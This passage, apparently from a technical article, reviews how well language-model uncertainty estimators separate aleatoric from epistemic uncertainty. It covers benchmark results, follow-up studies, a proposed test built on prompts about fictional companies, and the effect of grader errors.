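The contrast was sharper in larger models. On TriviaQA, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 for Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to 0.93 with 27 billion. On MAQA*, it fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often knows none of the answers and guesses, so a large spread does indicate ignorance. A larger model knows more of the answers, and more of its spread comes from the question. On AmbigQA*, model size made little difference (0.67 and 0.65). If the trend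 on MAQA* continues, the spread of answers will be an even poorer guide for the much larger commercial models of late 2026, but these experiments did not include any.

### Whether text frequency is the right truth

The benchmark's definition of epistemic uncertainty assumes that p* should match how often texts state each fact. Tomov and colleagues argue that an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution of its training data, so any remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric. They concede that no study they know of has shown language models approaching this distribution as their data grow.

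The model in the *Frozen* example that always says "Elsa" makes no mistakes but still has high epistemic uncertainty by this definition, about 0.89 on the benchmark. Instruction-tuned models often repeat one answer in this way, so their semantic entropy varies too little to rank the questions well. Part of the poor result therefore comes from this narrowing of the answers rather than from an inability to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. But base models narrow their answers less, and spread-based estimators still scored only 0.49 to 0.62 for them on MAQA*.

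Tomov and colleagues first tested the counts by repeating the estimation with two other text collections, RedPajama-V1 and the Pile. They compared the resulting distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence that ranges from 0 to 0.69. The average divergence from the Wikipedia estimates was 0.05 and 0.06 on MAQA*, and 0.07 and 0.09 on AmbigQA*. They call these values low, but averages this size still allow large differences on single questions. For example, when a question has two possible answers, the divergence between splits of 0.67/0.33 and 0.36/0.64 is 0.05, even though the more likely answer changes. The concordance scores were nevertheless similar with all three collections. For semantic entropy with Gemma 3 12B, they were between 0.53 and 0.55 on MAQA* and between 0.60 and 0.66 on AmbigQA*.

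The second check allowed for uncertainty in the counts. Tomov and colleagues replaced each p* with a range of distributions around it, wider when there were fewer passages. With the widest range, the concordance of semantic entropy fell from 0.55 to 0.50 on MAQA* and from 0.66 to 0.56 on AmbigQA*. The poor scores therefore do not come from treating the counts as exact. But adding uncertainty to a reference distribution tends to lower its agreement with any estimator, so the check can't show how the estimators would score against a more accurate p*.

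Neither check tests whether text frequency is the right measure of truth, because all the distributions come from counts of text. The benchmark is good evidence that these estimators do not track how far a model's distribution is from the frequencies in text. For a patient choosing a drug, the distance from what doctors would recommend matters more, and measuring that requires independent expert answers.

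### Better error detection on ambiguous questions

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, the most direct follow-up from 2026, accepts the diagnosis and proposes a remedy. It trains one model to predict whether a question is ambiguous and another to predict errors from uncertainty scores and that ambiguity estimate. In one example, both 256 and 21 are valid answers to a question about the number of levels in *Pac-Man*. The predicted probability of error was 73.8% with semantic entropy alone and nearly zero with the ambiguity estimate added.

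The paper measures success by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a system discards answers at random and 1 if it discards every wrong answer first. These are the results for semantic entropy and iterative prompting with Qwen3-14B, using the version of the method that trains separate error predictors for ambiguous and clear questions:

| Dataset and score | Score alone | With predicted ambiguity | With ambiguity labels |
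|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| AmbigQA, iterative prompting | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Predicted ambiguity helped more than the true ambiguity labels. The paper's explanation is that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. That may be part of the reason, but on TriviaQA the labels did not improve iterative prompting's score, while the predictions nearly tripled it. The ambiguity predictor has probably also learned which questions are hard, which would improve error detection without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. It recognised ambiguous questions only moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA.

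The labels for TriviaQA are also doubtful. A language model produced them, and the paper reports that about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. But the reported accuracies for ambiguous, clear and all questions are consistent with each other only if nearly half the questions were labeled ambiguous. Whichever figure is right, TriviaQA is not purely a test of single-answer questions. The paper's settings were also chosen on the same data used to report its TriviaQA and AmbigQA results, which tends to make scores higher than they would be on new questions.

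These experiments do not compare any estimate with the true epistemic uncertainty, so they leave the results on MAQA* and AmbigQA* unchallenged.

### A comparison of 24 black-box methods

The broadest test of methods that need only written answers has the same limitation. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* compared 24 such methods on four models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. It used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA, CoQA and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Methods that rely on repeated sampling drew five answers per question. GPT-5.1 graded the open-ended answers against reference answers.

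The next table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the four models and the three open-ended datasets.

| Type of method | Range of average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model states its confidence once | 0.70–0.77 |
| The model states its confidence in each of five samples, and the method averages them | 0.79–0.83 |
| Variation among sampled answers | 0.76–0.78 |
| Comparison of the model's written explanations | 0.70–0.76 |
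| Discussion or argument between copies of a model | 0.72–0.79 |
| Combinations of several signals | 0.78–0.83 |

No method was best everywhere. SteerConf, which asks for an answer and a confidence under prompts that encourage more or less caution, had the highest average AUROC (0.826). A method that asks the model to divide its confidence among several candidate answers and "none of the above" scored 0.825 when averaged over five samples. It was also the best calibrated, with an average gap of 8.6 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, against 16.2 for SteerConf. On the multiple-choice questions, having the model write an explanation for each option before judging them together gave the highest AUROC (0.86), while semantic entropy scored only 0.69.

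SteerConf's results for GPT-5-mini on CoQA show why AUROC is not enough for someone who needs a probability. The AUROC was 0.78, but confidence and accuracy differed by 44 points. The model was right 96% of the time, and some of the prompts made its confidence far too low.

This comparison is useful for choosing a warning signal, but it does not test separation, because it scores every method by whether the answer was correct and has no true distribution for any question. A method that mistakes several valid answers for ignorance would score only slightly worse on TriviaQA but might score much worse on MAQA*. The study's recommendations include tests designed for uncertainty and black-box methods that can identify the source of uncertainty.

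### Earlier tests on image classifiers

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran a more direct test on image classifiers in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, checking whether aleatoric and epistemic estimates vary independently. They applied the mutual information decomposition to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For every method, the two estimates ranked the images in a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

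Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet's training data and so the models have also learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis method was the best at recognising distorted photographs, and its estimates were unrelated to disagreement among human annotators, as purely epistemic estimates should be. However, Mucsányi and colleagues had trained it to detect the same distortions that the test used, and its lead disappeared when the distortions became slightly stronger.

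A low correlation is not enough to show separation, since random numbers would also have a low correlation with any estimate. A high correlation can occur even when both estimates are accurate. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the true quantities rise and fall together in a dataset, accurate estimates of them must too. The limit of 0.45 partly addresses this problem, but Mucsányi and colleagues calculated it from the models' own epistemic estimates, so it depends on how good those estimates are.

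De Jong and colleagues propose two conditions for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Consistency means that each estimate tracks the kind of uncertainty it is supposed to measure. Orthogonality means that it does not track the other kind, except through any link between the two kinds themselves. Consistency alone is not enough. Total uncertainty rises with both kinds, so a researcher who used it as both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimate would pass both consistency checks without separating them.

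To test both conditions, de Jong and colleagues changed one source of uncertainty at a time. They trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data to vary epistemic uncertainty, and scrambled between 0% and 100% of the labels to vary aleatoric uncertainty. With the mutual information decomposition, the epistemic estimate usually fell as the training set grew and changed little when they added label noise. The aleatoric estimate usually rose as the training set grew, even though the noise in the data stayed the same. The results were similar for a deep ensemble on ImageNet, where the epistemic estimate met both conditions but the aleatoric estimate failed orthogonality. The high correlations reported in 2024 therefore do not mean that both estimates are equally flawed.

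### A test for black-box users

Someone with only black-box access cannot retrain a model or scramble its training labels, but can change the prompt. Inventing the facts makes p* known exactly. For example, a prompt could list the eight employees of a fictional company and ask which of them will inspect a site on Friday. The user then varies two details:

- The prompt names the company's auditors or leaves their names out, which adds or removes a needed fact.
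- The company has one auditor, who carries out every inspection, or two, who draw lots before each one. This adds or removes a second possible answer.

The user decides who the auditors are, even when the prompt omits their names. Omitting the names does not change p*, because who holds the job is a settled fact that the model has not learned. With real questions, removing text can also change the meaning, as van Buuren's "AFC" example showed, so the question should be complete without the removed text.

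If the prompt gives no names and the model doesn't favour any employee, it gives each one a probability of 1/8. Its expected log loss is then ln 8, or 2.08, in both versions. With one auditor, all of this loss is epistemic. With two, 0.69 is aleatoric and 1.39 is epistemic.

The test has five steps:

1. Write all four versions for many fictional companies, with random names in random order, so that the model's preferences for particular names average out.
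2. Tell the model to choose a name even if it is unsure, because refusals would hide the spread of its guesses.
3. Calculate both estimates for every version.
4. Compare the versions that differ in one detail. When the names disappear, only the epistemic estimate should rise. When a second auditor joins and the prompt names both, only the aleatoric estimate should rise.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two estimates, and compare it with the correlation between the true values.

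A real model may give some names more often than others even when it has no information. In that case, the user can calculate its actual excess risk from the sampled answers, preferably with the Brier score, which stays finite even if the model never gives the right name.

The following results are invented. Estimator A passes the test and estimator B fails it.

| Version | True aleatoric | True epistemic | A: aleatoric | A: epistemic | B: aleatoric | B: epistemic |
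|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor, named | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| One auditor, not named | 0 | 2.08 | 0.06 | 1.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Two auditors, named | 0.69 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Two auditors, not named | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.96 | 1.06 |

Removing the single auditor's name raises A's epistemic estimate by 1.80 and its aleatoric estimate by only 0.04. It raises B's estimates by 1.01 and 0.92. Adding a second named auditor raises A's aleatoric estimate by 0.62 and its epistemic estimate by 0.03, while both of B's rise by about 0.3. B divides the total into two nearly equal parts. Each part rises with its own source of uncertainty, so B would pass a test of consistency alone.

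The correlation between the two estimates is above 0.99 for B and −0.15 for A, which is close to the correlation of −0.19 between the true values. The true correlation is not zero because the second auditor lowers the true epistemic uncertainty from 2.08 to 1.39 when the prompt gives no names. The epistemic estimate should therefore drop too, so that drop is not a failure.

Those two versions are also the hardest to tell apart, because the model's answers have the same distribution in both. The non-identifiability proof implies that no estimator that uses only this distribution can give the correct values for both. A successful estimator has to use something else, such as the statement in the prompt that the auditors draw lots.

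*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) suggests dividing the percentage increase in the epistemic estimate by the percentage increase in the aleatoric estimate after a researcher adds noise. A ratio of zero means perfect separation, and the paper treats anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination. For the change from one named auditor to two, the ratio is 0.02 for A and 0.78 for B. But percentages are unstable when the starting values are close to zero. If A's first epistemic estimate had been 0.01 instead of 0.05, its ratio would have been 0.23, although the estimate would have risen by only 0.07. A user should therefore also report the absolute changes.

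Questions about fictional companies test only one form of ignorance, in which the model has never seen the fact and is likely to be uncertain. They don't test confident errors, such as answering "glucagon" when asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack. To test these, a user can add real questions that have one known answer and that the model gets wrong in nearly every sample. The epistemic estimate for these questions should be high and the aleatoric estimate close to zero.

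### Errors made by automatic graders

The test with fictional names needs no grader because a program can match the names exactly. Open-ended answers usually need one, and automatic graders can disagree widely. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction* used both a small Gemma model and AlignScore, a program trained to check whether one text supports another. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on TriviaQA was 72% according to Gemma and 71% according to AlignScore, but on AmbigQA it was 53% and 33%. The gap was just as wide on AmbigQA's clear questions (55% and 35%), so ambiguity does not seem to be the cause. In one case, Gemma accepted "2001" where the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year", but AlignScore rejected it.

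Random grading errors make a good estimator look worse. Suppose that a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and that an estimator assigns every wrong answer a higher uncertainty than every right one, for an AUROC of 1. If the grader marks 8 of the right answers as wrong at random, the measured AUROC falls to 0.86, because those 8 score no higher on average than the other right answers.

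Grading errors that depend on the question can make a poor estimator look better. If the reference list for the question about type 2 diabetes contains only metformin, a strict grader will mark "a sulfonylurea" as wrong. A model is more likely to vary its answers when a question has several valid ones, so the spread of its answers will seem to predict mistakes when the grader has in fact rejected valid answers. The estimator then scores better for treating variation among valid answers as ignorance, which is the flaw the test should reveal.

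A user can check the grader by marking a random sample of answers by hand, without seeing the uncertainty scores. The sample should include questions with one valid answer and questions with several, as well as cases where the model's answers agree and cases where they vary. An overall error rate can hide differences between these groups. With 200 answers in a group and an error rate of 5%, the standard error of that rate is about 1.5 percentage points. If the grader rejects correct answers more often when the model's answers vary, the user should correct the reference lists before comparing estimators.
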